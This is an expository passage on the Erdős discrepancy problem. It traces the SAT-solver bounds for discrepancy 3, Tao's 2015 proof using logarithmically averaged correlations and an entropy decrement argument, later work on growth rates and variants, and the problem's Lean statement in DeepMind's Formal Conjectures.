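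Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2014) found longer sequences by narrowing the search. In *On the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, they observed that long sequences of discrepancy 2 tend to be multiplicative, and they added this pattern to the formula as a requirement. When they imposed it on only part of the sequence, a solver reached 31,500 terms in about 14 hours.

Requiring complete multiplicativity helped even more, because the solver then had to choose only the signs at the roughly 12,000 primes up to 127,645 and check only the sums along step 1. To speed up the search further, Le Bras and colleagues fixed the first 730 terms to match the base-3 example with f(3) = −1. That example reaches a sum of 4 at term 820 (1010101 in base 3). In 75 minutes, the solver found different signs at the larger primes that kept the sums within 3 for 127,645 terms.

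No completely multiplicative sequence of discrepancy 3 is longer than 127,645 terms. Le Bras and colleagues used a solver that ruled out length 127,646 in about 60 hours, but the certificate filled 335 gigabytes, too much for the usual checkers. Konev and Lisitsa separately found the same limit with a certificate of about 1.28 gigabytes. When their formula included only the sums along step 1, the certificate shrank to 0.84 gigabytes, well below the size of the file they had already checked for C = 2.

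The first impossible length in the completely multiplicative case cannot be prime, because the sign at a prime can be chosen freely to move the sum back towards zero. The known values are all composite: 10 = 2 × 5 for C = 1, 247 = 13 × 19 for C = 2 and 127,646 = 2 × 63,823 for C = 3. Polymath5 had already established the limit of 246 terms for C = 2.

The table compares these limits with those for all sign sequences. In the middle column, the product rule applies only to numbers with no common factor.

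| Bound | Completely multiplicative | Multiplicative | All sign sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| C = 2 | 246 | 344 | 1,160 |
| C = 3 | 127,645 | 127,645 | at least 130,000 |

Konev and Lisitsa were surprised that the first two columns agree for C = 3, since the weaker condition allows longer sequences for C = 1 and C = 2. They obtained the sequence of length 130,000 by requiring complete multiplicativity only for the first 127,600 terms. The search took under two hours, but they could not get much beyond that length.

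### Why the cases do not add up to a proof

The last entry in the table is only a lower bound. An upper limit for C = 3 would require a proof that covers every sign sequence of some length greater than 130,000. Requiring extra structure makes long sequences easier to find, but it cannot help with that proof, because ruling out the structured sequences does not rule out the others. Without added structure, the solvers could not find sequences much longer than 14,000 terms, about a tenth of the minimum length for such a proof. Konev and Lisitsa concluded that a brute-force solution was unlikely without new ideas.

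No upper limit seems to have appeared since. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Maximum length of a +- 1 sequence of discrepancy n* gives the maximum lengths as 0, 11 and 1,160 for C = 0, 1 and 2, and lists no further terms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) gives only a lower bound for C = 3, the old figure of 13,000. One commenter on Lipton's post extrapolated from the first two cases to a limit of around a million, without much confidence.

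For C = 4 the sequences are longer. Le Bras and colleagues give a construction that turns any sequence of discrepancy C into one nine times as long with discrepancy at most C + 1. One way is to repeat the eight signs + − − + − + + − and insert the next term of the original sequence after each repetition. For any step size, each complete run of signs between two inserted terms sums to 0, and an incomplete run contributes at most 1 in absolute value. The inserted terms contribute at most C, because they form a homogeneous progression of the original sequence.

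This turns a sequence of 127,645 terms into one of 1,148,805 terms with discrepancy at most 4, and a sequence of 130,000 terms into one of 1,170,000. The maximum length therefore grows at least ninefold each time C increases by 1, and it grows more than a hundredfold from C = 1 to C = 2.

Faster computers would not let this method prove Erdős's full conjecture. As Konev said in the university's announcement, "a computer cannot check the infinity of all numbers". With enough time and memory, a solver could settle any given C, but each calculation deals with only one bound, and the conjecture covers infinitely many.

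## 2015: Tao's proof

Polymath5 had lacked information about multiplicative functions over short intervals. Kaisa Matomäki of the University of Turku and Maksym Radziwiłł of Rutgers University provided it in January 2015 in *Multiplicative functions in short intervals*. They compared a multiplicative function's average over a short interval, from x to x + h, with its average over the range from X to 2X. If the function's values are real numbers between −1 and 1, the two averages are close for almost every x in the range, as long as h goes to infinity with X, however slowly. Earlier results needed intervals as long as a fixed power of x.

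The Liouville function, for example, averages out to 0 over long ranges. The new theorem implies that its +1s and −1s are also nearly equally common in almost every short interval. The editors of *Discrete Analysis* recalled that mathematicians had previously thought that proving anything about correlations between nearby values of such functions was out of reach.

### From a blog comment to two papers

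Tao began working with Matomäki and Radziwiłł on applications. On 4 September 2015 they posted *Sign patterns of the Liouville and Möbius functions*, in which they proved that each of the eight possible sign patterns for three consecutive values of the Liouville function appears in a positive proportion of places. Tao described the work on his blog two days later and compared part of the reasoning to a Sudoku puzzle.

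On 9 September Uwe Stroinski, a mathematics instructor in Reutlingen, Germany, commented that the Sudoku-like arguments reminded him of Polymath5, where he and others had tried to prove without a computer that infinite completely multiplicative sign sequences have discrepancy greater than 3. He asked whether the new results could help. Gil Kalai reconstructed the exchange in a comment on *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy*. Tao first answered that there was some similarity "on the surface". He told Quanta Magazine that the new method had seemed suited to building sequences that keep their sums small for a while, but he needed to show that no sequence can do so forever. After a second reader repeated Stroinski's question, Tao looked again and noticed a link to a conjecture by the number theorist Peter Elliott.

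Elliott's conjecture is roughly that, for a multiplicative function g, pairs of values such as g(n) and g(n+1) are uncorrelated in the long run unless g resembles a Dirichlet character. Earlier that year, Matomäki, Radziwiłł and Tao had found that Elliott's original wording was too strong to be true, and had repaired it. On 11 September Tao published an argument on his blog that the repaired conjecture implies Erdős's.

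Nobody had proved the repaired conjecture. Tao proved only a weaker version, in which each n counts with weight 1/n, and found that this was enough. According to Quanta Magazine, the decisive idea came to him while he was waiting for his son to finish a piano lesson. On 17 September, eight days after Stroinski's comment, he submitted two papers. *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2015) contains the weighted theorem, and *The Erdős discrepancy problem* uses it to prove Erdős's conjecture. In the second paper, Tao thanks Stroinski for suggesting the connection. The proof does not rely on computer calculation.

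### Bounded sums force correlations

Suppose that some sign sequence has finite discrepancy. Polymath5's reduction then supplies a random completely multiplicative function g with values on the unit circle, and a fixed number B, such that

E|s(n)|² ≤ B for every n, where s(n) = g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(n).

Tao derives a contradiction from this. He begins with short sums, which are differences of two long ones:

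g(n+1) + g(n+2) + ... + g(n+H) = s(n+H) − s(n).

Since |u − v|² is never more than 2|u|² + 2|v|², the expected square of a short sum is at most 4B, however large H is. The same bound holds for the expected value of the average square over many starting points n. Tao takes n from √X to X, where X is very large, and gives each n the weight 1/n. This average is never negative, so it is at most 400B with a probability of at least 99%. From here on, one can think of g as a single function for which this holds.

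Now expand the square. Writing ḡ for the complex conjugate of g,

|g(n+1) + ... + g(n+H)|² = the sum of g(n+h)ḡ(n+k) over all h and k from 1 to H.

The H terms with h = k all equal 1, so they contribute H. If H is at least 800B, the average of the whole expression is at most H/2, so the other H(H − 1) terms must cancel at least half of that contribution. For at least one pair of different shifts h and k, the weighted average of g(n+h)ḡ(n+k) must therefore have an absolute value greater than 1/(2H). This lower bound does not shrink as X grows.

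So a function's sums can stay bounded only if its nearby values are correlated. Random signs do not have bounded sums, because their cross terms average to zero and so do not cancel the H. The base-3 function f of Borwein, Choi and Coons, whose sums grow very slowly, has strong correlations. Whenever n is one more than a multiple of 3, f(n) = +1 and f(n+1) = −1. For other n, the products f(n)f(n+1) average to zero, so the average over all n is −1/3.

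### What it means to pretend

Tao's weighted theorem identifies the functions that can have such correlations. Below, χ stands for any Dirichlet character and χ₃ for the one with period 3. A character correlates with itself because it is periodic. So does the function n^(it), for any real t. Its value is the point on the unit circle at angle t log n, and it is completely multiplicative because log(mn) = log m + log n. When n is much larger than |t|, moving from n to n + 1 barely changes the angle, so neighbouring values nearly agree.

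The theorem shows that, in a precise sense, products of these two types are the only sources of correlation. To measure how far g is from χ(n)n^(it), take the sum

Σ (1 − Re(g(p)χ̄(p)p^(−it))) / p

over all primes p up to X, where Re denotes the real part. A prime contributes 0 if g(p) equals χ(p)p^(it), and never more than 2/p. The function g "pretends" to be χ(n)n^(it) if the whole sum stays below a bound that does not depend on X.

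The sum of 1/p over all primes is infinite, so a function that disagrees with χ(n)n^(it) at a fixed proportion of the primes cannot pretend to be it. But the sum over primes up to X grows extremely slowly, roughly like log log X, and is only about 5.7 when X is 10^100, so X must be very large to tell the two cases apart.

The function f agrees with χ₃ at every prime except 3, where χ₃ is 0, so the sum is 1/3 for every X from 3 upwards, and f pretends to be χ₃. The Liouville function is −1 at every prime, so it disagrees with χ₃ at every prime that is one more than a multiple of 3. These are about half of the primes, and each contributes 2/p, so the sum is unbounded. The sum is also unbounded for every other character and every fixed t, so the Liouville function does not pretend to be any of these functions.

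For completely multiplicative functions on the unit circle, the theorem can be put as follows:

For any two different shifts h and k and any δ > 0, there is a number A such that the following holds for all large enough X. If the weighted average of g(n+h)ḡ(n+k) for n from √X to X has absolute value greater than δ, then the sum over primes is less than A for some character χ of period at most A and some real number t with |t| ≤ AX.

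Here, H depends only on B, and there are finitely many pairs of shifts up to H, so a single A works for all of them. Therefore g must pretend to be χ(n)n^(it) for a character χ whose period has a fixed bound.

### The entropy decrement argument

The proof of this theorem is the most original part of the work and is easiest to follow for neighbouring values. Suppose that g does not pretend to be any χ(n)n^(it), but that the weighted average of g(n)ḡ(n+1) is a number c that is not small.

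Tao first multiplies by primes. For any prime p,

g(pn)ḡ(pn+p) = g(p)ḡ(p) × g(n)ḡ(n+1) = g(n)ḡ(n+1),

because g(p)ḡ(p) = |g(p)|² = 1. The correlation between neighbours thus reappears between numbers at distance p, if the first of them is a multiple of p. The weights 1/n matter here. They give every doubling of n, from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million, about the same total weight. Multiplying all the numbers by p moves the range from √X to X slightly upwards on this scale, which hardly affects the average. If all n counted equally, most of the weight would lie near the top of the range, and the shift could change the average completely.

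Next, take a window of L consecutive numbers, n+1 to n+L, for a random n, and a set of primes somewhat smaller than L. Find all pairs in the window that differ by a prime p in the set and whose smaller member is divisible by p. Add up the products g(n+j)ḡ(n+j+p) for these pairs. A prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p, and the reciprocals of the primes in the set add up to about 1/log L, so the expected total is comparable to cL/log L.

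This total depends on the values of g in the window and on the remainders of n modulo the chosen primes, which determine where the multiples of each prime fall. If the values and the remainders were independent, one could replace the divisibility condition with a factor of 1/p, leaving a sum over all pairs at distance p. Fourier analysis bounds that sum by comparing g with waves inside the window. Matomäki, Radziwiłł and Tao had proved in March 2015 that a function that does not pretend has almost no correlation with such waves in most windows. The total would then be much smaller than cL/log L, which is a contradiction.

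But there is no obvious reason for the values of g to be independent of the remainders. The prime factors of n+j determine g(n+j), and the remainders reveal some of those factors. Tao measured the dependence with Shannon entropy and proved that it is weak for at least one window length.

The entropy of a random quantity V is

Ent(V) = Σ P(v) log(1/P(v)),

where the sum runs over its possible values v. It measures how much information it takes on average to describe V. A quantity with only one possible value has entropy 0, and L independent coin tosses have entropy L log 2. The mutual information of V and R,

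I = Ent(V) + Ent(R) − Ent(V, R),

is the amount that one saves in describing V by already knowing R. It is 0 exactly when the two are independent. Let V be the list of values of g in the window, rounded so that there are only finitely many possibilities, and let R be the list of remainders.

Now place k windows of length L side by side. One way to describe all their values is to describe R first and then each window in turn, saving I every time. It is enough to describe R once, because moving forward by L simply adds L to every remainder. Writing V' for the combined list of kL values, this gives

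Ent(V') ≤ Ent(R) + k × (Ent(V) − I).

Ent(R) is at most a constant times L. Dividing by kL gives

Ent(V')/(kL) ≤ Ent(V)/L − I/L + (a constant)/k.

The left side is the entropy per number in the long window, and Ent(V)/L is the entropy per number in the short one. If the values and the remainders share a lot of information, lengthening the window therefore lowers the entropy per number, and this drop is called the entropy decrement.

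The entropy per number starts below a fixed bound and can never be negative, so its total decrease is limited. Suppose that I exceeded L/(log L × log log log L) at every length L. Tao repeatedly lengthens the window, each time by a factor k a little larger than log L, so that the term with 1/k cancels at most half of the gain. Each step would then lower the entropy per number by at least 1/(2 log L × log log log L). The window grows slowly enough for these reductions to add up to infinity, so the entropy per number would eventually be negative, which is impossible. Therefore, I is at most L/(log L × log log log L) for some length L.

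This is only just enough. The number of primes in the set is a fixed fraction of L/log L, so for large L the shared information is tiny compared with the number of primes. Knowing every value of g in the window then reveals almost nothing about the remainder modulo a typical prime. Tao combines this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its mean. He shows that replacing the divisibility condition by the factor 1/p changes the total very little, which gives the contradiction at that L.

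Tao compared the idea to a magician's choice, in which an audience member seems to choose freely but the magician has a trick ready for either option. At every length, either the sum is under control or the entropy drops. The entropy cannot drop forever, so some length must work, but nobody knows in advance which one. Tao names this as a key reason he could not remove the weights 1/n.

The theorem was new even for the Liouville function λ. Sieve methods, the usual tools for problems about primes, cannot establish such correlation estimates on their own because of an obstacle called the parity problem. Tao got around it by using the multiplication rule at small primes. It follows that each of the four sign patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− accounts for exactly a quarter of all pairs λ(n), λ(n+1) when each n has weight 1/n. The method does not apply to the twin prime conjecture, which involves no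 multiplicative function of this kind.

### The final contradiction

The function g must now closely resemble χ(n)n^(it), where the period q of χ is bounded. This is not yet a contradiction, because χ itself has bounded sums. The rest of the proof uses the fact that g, unlike χ, is never 0.

Polymath5 had already handled the case of real values, without the factor n^(it). To extend the argument, Tao writes

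g(n) = χ̃(n) × n^(it) × u(n).

Here χ̃ is χ with its zeros filled in. It is the completely multiplicative function that equals χ at primes that do not divide q and equals g at primes that do. The factor u(n) accounts for the remaining differences and pretends to be the constant 1. If q = 1, then χ̃ is 1 everywhere and its sums grow, so the remaining case is q > 1.

Tao removes the two extra factors from the short sums, which may now have any length H:

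- For n^(it), he repeats the argument with a much smaller cutoff than X, which gives a second character and a second, smaller t. If the original t were much larger, two functions of the form χ(n)n^(it) with very different values of t would have to pretend to be each other. Known results about the zeros of L-functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, rule this out. So t is small compared with almost all the n in the average, and n^(it) is nearly constant over each short sum. A constant factor on the unit circle does not affect the absolute value.
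- For u(n), he groups the starting points n by their remainder modulo a high power of q. Apart from a few exceptional remainders, all short sums in a group contain the same pattern of values of χ̃. The function u has nearly the same average in every group, and this average is not close to 0. Averaging within each group therefore replaces u by a constant.

This leaves a bound on the filled-in character χ̃ alone. The average of |χ̃(a+1) + ... + χ̃(a+H)|² over all starting points a is at most a constant that does not depend on H.

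The last step shows that this average must grow with H. Suppose for simplicity that q is prime, and sort the numbers in the short sum by how often q divides them, as in the base-3 calculation. If n = q^b × m and q does not divide m, then χ̃(n) = z^b × χ(m), where z = χ̃(q) is a point on the unit circle. The short sum is therefore

V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + z³V₃ + ...,

where V_b is the sum of χ(n/q^b) over the multiples of q^b in the interval.

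These parts are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any part with the complex conjugate of another averages to zero over all starting points. Moving the interval forward by q leaves V₀ unchanged, because χ has period q, and changes each term χ(m) in V₁ to χ(m+1). Over q such moves, each term of V₁ runs through a whole period of χ, so its values add up to 0. V₀ stays the same, so its products with the conjugate of V₁ also add up to 0. The same argument works for later parts, with moves of length q², q³ and so on. Tao uses Fourier analysis to cover periods that are not prime.

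In the average of the square, all the cross terms therefore vanish, and since every power of z has absolute value 1, what remains is

average of |V₀|² + average of |V₁|² + average of |V₂|² + ...

An individual part can vanish for some lengths H. For instance, V₀ is 0 if H is a multiple of q. Tao therefore averages over all lengths from H to 2H. Lengthening the interval by q^b adds exactly one term to V_b, and this term has absolute value 1 unless q divides m, so V_b usually cannot be close to 0 both before and after the change. Every power q^b well below H therefore contributes at least a fixed positive amount to the average square. The number of such powers is proportional to log H, so the average square is at least a constant times log H. This exceeds the bound for large enough H, which completes the proof.

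The bound on the period q does not depend on H. This matters because if q could grow with H, there might be no powers of q between 1 and H to add up.

With q = 3 and z = 1, χ̃ is the function f, whose sums grow like log n at endpoints n whose base-3 digits are all 1s. Tao cannot choose such endpoints, because g is random and z may be any point on the unit circle. He instead uses orthogonality to bound the average square from below for every z. For f, each power of 3 below H contributes 4/9 to the average square over starting points and lengths, which therefore grows like (4/9) log₃ H. A typical short sum then has size about √(log H), which is smaller than log H but still unbounded.

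The same formula shows why the argument does not apply to χ itself. A character is 0 at its own period, so z = 0 and only V₀ remains, whose average square is bounded. Replacing the zeros with values on the unit circle restores all the other parts.

### The theorem for vectors

Tao proved more than Erdős had asked. A Hilbert space is a space of vectors, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles make sense. The full theorem is this:

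For every sequence v(1), v(2), v(3), ... of vectors of length 1 in a real or complex Hilbert space, and every number C, there are positive whole numbers n and d such that the vector v(d) + v(2d) + ... + v(nd) is longer than C.

Erdős's conjecture is a special case of Tao's theorem, because the real numbers form a one-dimensional Hilbert space whose only vectors of length 1 are +1 and −1. The theorem also covers sequences of points on the complex unit circle.

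The more general version takes no extra work to prove. In Polymath5's reduction, the Fourier coefficients become vectors, but their squared lengths still add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The theorem for vectors also implies the statement about random functions. Random variables with a finite expected square form a Hilbert space in which the squared length of a variable is its expected square. Since |g(n)| = 1, the values g(1), g(2), g(3), ... of a random multiplicative function are vectors of length 1 in this space, so the theorem applies to them. The two results are therefore equivalent.

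Polymath5 had also shown that the theorem for vectors is equivalent to the existence of the weights in Moses Charikar's proposed inequality. Tao's proof therefore implies that such weights exist, but it does not produce them.

### Checking and publication

The Aperiodical's *Terence Tao has solved the Erdős discrepancy problem!* (2015) noted that Tao had submitted the paper to *Discrete Analysis*, a free online journal announced the week before. The journal, run by Gowers, used conventional peer review but accepted only papers already public as preprints, so other mathematicians could check the argument while the referee was reading it.

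The *Nature* story in *Scientific American* reported that the proof had not yet been peer reviewed but that experts had raised no concerns. Kalai said he was "completely confident" in it. In *Quanta Magazine*, Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal and University College London, called it a wonderful breakthrough.

Other mathematicians also worked through the details. In his paper, Tao thanks eight named people and several anonymous blog commenters for corrections and comments on the blog post and earlier versions, and the referee for a thorough reading. Granville noticed that the cross terms in the last step of the proof cancel exactly, which let Tao simplify that step.

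According to Ohio State University's lecture notes *Erdős Discrepancy Problem* (2022), the journal accepted the paper on 4 November 2015. The journal published it on 28 February 2016 as its first article. The proof depends on a weighted theorem from Tao's paper on two-point correlations. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*, a Cambridge University Press journal, received that paper on 17 September 2015 and accepted it on 18 August 2016, almost six months after the discrepancy proof appeared. Both halves of the argument have therefore passed peer review.

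Kannan Soundararajan of Stanford University, who had developed the theory of "pretentious" functions with Granville, helped explain the work to other mathematicians. He presented the theorem of Matomäki and Radziwiłł in *The Liouville function in short intervals* (2016) for the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where experts explain other people's recent results. His simplified account of Tao's proof appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, online in September 2017 and in print the next year. By then number theorists were building on the weighted theorem. *The structure of correlations of multiplicative functions at almost all scales* (2018), which Tao wrote with Joni Teräväinen, lists the two-point case as established and studies correlations among larger numbers of values.

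## 2016 to 2026: growth rates, variants and formal statements

Tao's theorem guarantees that the sums of every sign sequence eventually exceed any given bound, but it does not establish how soon. Let D(N) be the smallest possible discrepancy of a sign sequence of N terms. The computations of 2014 give D(11) = 1, D(1,160) = 2 and D(130,000) = 3. The theorem implies that D(N) goes to infinity, and the base-3 example shows that it grows no faster than a constant times log N.

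Erdős conjectured that D(N) cannot grow more slowly than log N, meaning that it is at least c log N for some constant c > 0 and all large N. primereboot's *Problem #67*, a copy of the database entry from January 2026, lists papers from 1964, 1965 and 1981 in which Erdős made this conjecture. The conjecture is still open.

The growth rate of D(N) determines how long a sequence with a given discrepancy can be. In the table below, K is a constant greater than 1 that may differ from row to row.

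| If D(N) grows like | the longest sequence of discrepancy C has about |
|---|---|
| log N | K^C terms |
| √(log N) | K^(C²) terms |
| √(log log N) | exp(K^(C²)) terms |

The known maximum lengths are too few to distinguish between these. The maximum length grows by a factor of about 105 from C = 1 to C = 2, and by a factor of at least 112 from C = 2 to C = 3. Erdős's conjecture allows large factors, but not factors that increase without limit.

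### A slower example with vectors

The conjecture fails if vectors replace the signs. Tao takes unit vectors e₀, e₁, e₂, ... that are all perpendicular to one another. He writes each number as 3^b × m, where 3 does not divide m, and sets

v(3^b × m) = χ₃(m) × e_b.

This is the base-3 example with a separate direction for each power of 3. The first 13 signs of that example add up to 3, while the first 13 vectors add up to e₀ + e₁ + e₂, which has length √3 by Pythagoras's theorem. Along any step, the coefficient of each e_b in the sum is −1, 0 or 1, so a sum up to N is never longer than the square root of the number of base-3 digits of N. The discrepancy therefore grows like √(log N). Tao thought it reasonable to conjecture that this is the slowest possible growth for vectors, but was unsure whether sign sequences could match it.

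One natural attempt is to replace the vectors e_b with independent random signs. For any fixed n, the expected square of the sum is then at most the number of base-3 digits of n, just as for the vectors. But n can depend on the signs. At least half of the first k + 1 random signs are equal. If n has the digit 1 at those places and 0 elsewhere, the sum up to n is at least (k + 1)/2 in absolute value. The discrepancy is therefore of order log N again, and Tao knew of no sign sequence with significantly slower growth.

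### What mathematicians can prove about growth

The proved lower bounds are far weaker. Surprisingly, the completely multiplicative functions with the smallest known sums, which closely resemble Dirichlet characters, are the easier ones to handle. *Multiplicative functions that are close to their mean* (Klurman, Mangerel and colleagues, 2019) considers functions that equal χ(p)p^(it) at all but finitely many primes p. If such a function differs from χ(p)p^(it) at some prime where its absolute value is 1, its partial sums reach a constant times log x for infinitely many x. Borwein, Choi and Coons had proved this for sign functions with one exceptional prime q, using the base-q digits of x. Two exceptional primes would require controlling the digits of x in two bases at once, which is poorly understood, so the 2019 paper uses a different method. The paper conjectures that with k exceptional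 primes the true growth rate is (log x)^k.

For a function that does not pretend to be any χ(n)n^(it), one would expect larger sums, but the proof depends on how quickly the correlations between nearby values die out. Suppose that the weighted correlations at all distances below H are at most ε. Expanding the square as in Tao's proof shows that the average squared sum over H consecutive numbers is at least

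H − H²ε,

which is H/2 if H = 1/(2ε). Smaller correlations thus force larger sums. Tao's theorem makes ε as small as one likes for large enough x. It could in principle give an explicit growth rate for arbitrary sign sequences, but he expected that rate to be far below √(log N).

Helfgott and Radziwiłł (2021), in *Expansion, divisibility and parity*, improved the correlation estimate by replacing the entropy argument. They study a network that links each number n to n + p and n − p for every prime p that divides n and belongs to a chosen set. Apart from a small set of exceptions, random walks on this network spread out quickly over the nearby numbers. For the Liouville function λ, this bounds the weighted average of λ(n)λ(n+1) up to x by a constant times 1/√(log log x). They write that extending the estimate to other multiplicative functions should give partial sums of order √(log log x)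 for every completely multiplicative sign function, but they leave the extension to others.

In *Beyond the Erdős discrepancy problem in function fields*, the best bound Klurman, Mangerel and Teräväinen (2022) could cite for completely multiplicative functions with values on the unit circle was (log log x)^c for some explicit c > 0. They refer to Helfgott and Radziwiłł and to R. McNamara's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Dynamical Methods for the Sarnak and Chowla Conjectures*. This bound is far below the growth Erdős conjectured. For x = 10^100, log x is about 230, while (log log x)^c with c = 1/2 is about 2.3.

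Better bounds may now be possible. *Effective logarithmic two-point Chowla bounds in every window* (Hughes, 2026) reviews newer estimates for the Liouville function, including one by Pilatte. His estimate improves on the trivial bound by a power of log x, whereas Helfgott and Radziwiłł improved on it by only a power of log log x. Estimates for the Liouville function alone are not enough for the discrepancy problem, but Hughes also cites a quantitative theorem by Tao and Teräväinen for more general multiplicative functions. It is unclear whether anyone has used this theorem to improve the discrepancy bound.

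*On Elliott's conjecture and applications* (2023) bounds how often the partial sums are large for non-pretentious functions. Each number n is weighted by 1/n. For any large M, the numbers n at which the partial sum has absolute value at least M then make up at least about 1/M³ of the total weight up to x, for arbitrarily large x. If their share were smaller, nearly all sums over H consecutive numbers would be below 2M in absolute value. With H a suitable multiple of M², the average square of these sums would then be at most H/10, but weak correlations force it to be at least H/2.

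### Multiplicative functions with bounded sums

Tao's theorem excludes bounded partial sums for completely multiplicative sign functions, but other multiplicative sign functions can have them, as the alternating sequence shows. Tao classified such functions in part, and Oleksiy Klurman completed the classification. Marco Aymone states the result in *The Erdős discrepancy problem over the squarefree and cubefree integers* (2019):

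A multiplicative function f with values +1 and −1 has bounded partial sums if and only if there is a positive integer m such that f(n + m) = f(n) for every n and f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(m) = 0.

The alternating sequence satisfies this with m = 2. Another example takes the value −1 at numbers divisible by exactly one of 2 and 3, and +1 elsewhere. It repeats the pattern + − − − + +, and its partial sums stay between −2 and 1. Neither sequence contradicts Erdős's conjecture, because both are periodic.

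The values of a completely multiplicative function f may also be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Klurman, Mangerel and colleagues found which of these functions have bounded partial sums, provided that the sum of (1 − |f(p)|)/p over all primes is finite. For the partial sums to be bounded, f(p) must equal χ(p)p^(it), for some non-principal character χ, at all but finitely many primes, and |f(p)| must be less than 1 at each of the exceptions. In the base-3 example, setting f(3) = 1/2 instead of 1 means that a digit 1 in the 3^b place contributes (1/2)^b to the sum. The sums therefore never reach 2, whereas they are unbounded when f(3) is +1 or −1.

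The same paper settles a version of the problem for squarefree numbers, those not divisible by any square greater than 1. About 61% of whole numbers are squarefree. The theorem is:

For every multiplicative function g with values +1 and −1, the sums of g(n) over the squarefree numbers n up to x are unbounded.

This does not follow from Tao's theorem, because leaving out a number is the same as putting a zero there, and sequences with zeros, such as the characters, can have bounded sums. Aymone had conjectured the result and shown that any counterexample would have to closely resemble a real character. He had also proved that completely multiplicative sign functions have unbounded sums over the cubefree numbers, those not divisible by any cube greater than 1.

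Klurman and colleagues call their main tool the rotation trick. Suppose a sign function differs from a real character χ at infinitely many primes. Using a sieve and the Chinese remainder theorem, which guarantees numbers with prescribed remainders, they construct two intervals of equal length on which the function has the same values except at k chosen positions. At each of these positions, a prime where the function differs from χ divides the number in the second interval but not the one in the first, which reverses the sign. If all k signs change from + to −, the sums over the two intervals differ by 2k, so at least one sum has absolute value k or more.

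*Bounded Exponential Sums with Multiplicative Coefficients* (2025) extends this kind of classification to sums in which each f(n) is multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1 whose angle changes by a fixed amount from one term to the next.

### Weighted sums

Frantzikinakis (2020), in *Good weights for the Erdős discrepancy problem*, asks what happens if one multiplies the kth term of each sum by a weight w(k) of absolute value at most 1. He calls w a good weight if, for every sequence f of complex numbers of absolute value 1 and every C, there are d and m such that

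|w(1)f(d) + w(2)f(2d) + ... + w(m)f(md)| ≥ C.

Tao's theorem shows that the constant weight 1 is good, but some weights are not. For example, let f be any completely multiplicative sign function and take w(k) = (−1)^k f(k). Since f(kd) = f(k)f(d), the kth term of the sum is (−1)^k f(d), and the sum always has absolute value 0 or 1.

Frantzikinakis proves that w(k) = exp(2πiαk²) is good for every irrational α, and so are the weights with higher powers of k. The weights exp(2πiαk) are not good, because their sums are bounded when f is 1 everywhere. Weights chosen by independent coin tosses are good with probability 1. None of this implies Tao's theorem, since irregular weights make the problem easier. Frantzikinakis left open whether f(2d) + f(5d) + f(10d) + ... + f((m² + 1)d) must be unbounded as d and m vary.

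Gowers had proposed a different strengthening in his survey. He conjectured that, for any C, every large enough square table of real numbers with 1s on the diagonal has two homogeneous progressions, one of rows and one of columns, such that the entries where they cross add up to at least C in absolute value. If the entry in row i and column j is x(i)x(j), this total is the product of the sums of x along the two progressions, so one of those sums is at least √C in absolute value and Erdős's conjecture follows. Tao did not know how to prove the general statement, although he thought the Fourier argument could be adapted to tables of +1s and −1s.

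### Polynomials in place of numbers

Number theorists often test a question on polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a prime. Polynomials with leading coefficient 1 take the place of the positive whole numbers, and irreducible polynomials that of the primes. But polynomials have no single natural order, and Klurman, Mangerel and Teräväinen show that the answer depends on which polynomials one adds up.

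| Polynomials in each sum | Can a completely multiplicative sign function have bounded sums? |
|---|---|
| All up to a given degree | Yes, and there are uncountably many examples |
| All that share their higher coefficients with a given polynomial | Yes, but only if it is nearly a character |
| All up to a given place when coefficients are read as base-q digits | No |

Polymath5 had found the first example of bounded sums up to a given degree. There are about q^N polynomials of degree N or less but only N + 1 such sums, too few to detect most imbalances. In the second row, if q is odd, the function must match a character at every irreducible polynomial except one, apart from a possible sign that depends only on the degree.

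These are the counterparts of the base-3 example, whose sums grow because a stretch of whole numbers can include one more number with remainder 1 than with remainder 2 when divided by 3. Large enough sets of the second kind contain every remainder equally often, so they have no such surplus. Klurman and colleagues regard this as evidence that modified characters also have the smallest possible sums over the whole numbers.

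### The formal statement of Problem 67

Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which people state theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. Google DeepMind's entry for Problem 67 contains Tao's theorem for sign sequences under the name `Erdos67.erdos_67`. The statement consists of these parts:

- `(f : ℕ → { x : ℝ // x ∈ {-1, 1} })` introduces the sequence f. It assigns to each natural number a real number x that is either −1 or 1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, but the statement never uses f(0).
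- `(C : ℝ)` introduces a real number C.
- `(hC : 0 < C)` is the assumption that C is positive, with the label `hC`. The colon after it separates the assumptions from the conclusion.
- `∃ d ≥ 1, ∃ m ≥ 1,` means that there are a step d and a length m, both at least 1.
- `C < |∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 m, ↑(f (k * d))|` is the inequality they satisfy. `Finset.Icc 1 m` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to m, so the sum is f(d) + f(2d) + ... + f(md). The arrow turns each value into an ordinary real number, so that Lean can add them.

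The quantifiers are in the same order as in Tao's theorem. A second statement covers sequences of complex numbers of absolute value 1. Comments in ordinary language describe both statements as true and credit Tao with the proof.

Those comments are for human readers, and Lean does not check them. Lean can check that a statement is well formed without a proof that it is true. A formal proof must also derive the conclusion step by step from the axioms. Authors can record a statement alone by writing `sorry` where the proof belongs, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The DeepMind entry is therefore good evidence that the company regards the problem as solved by Tao, but it is not a computer verification of his argument.

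Searches of the web and of preprints found no complete machine-checked proof of Tao's theorem, in Lean or any other system, although one may exist. Producing one would be a substantial project, because it would have to include the Fourier reduction, the theorem on two-point correlations and the results on short intervals that theorem relies on, but it is probably within reach of current AI. On Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, the program Axiom Prover has solved 264 problems, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved on paper. For the discrepancy problem, computers have checked proofs for particular bounds, including C = 2 for all sign sequences.

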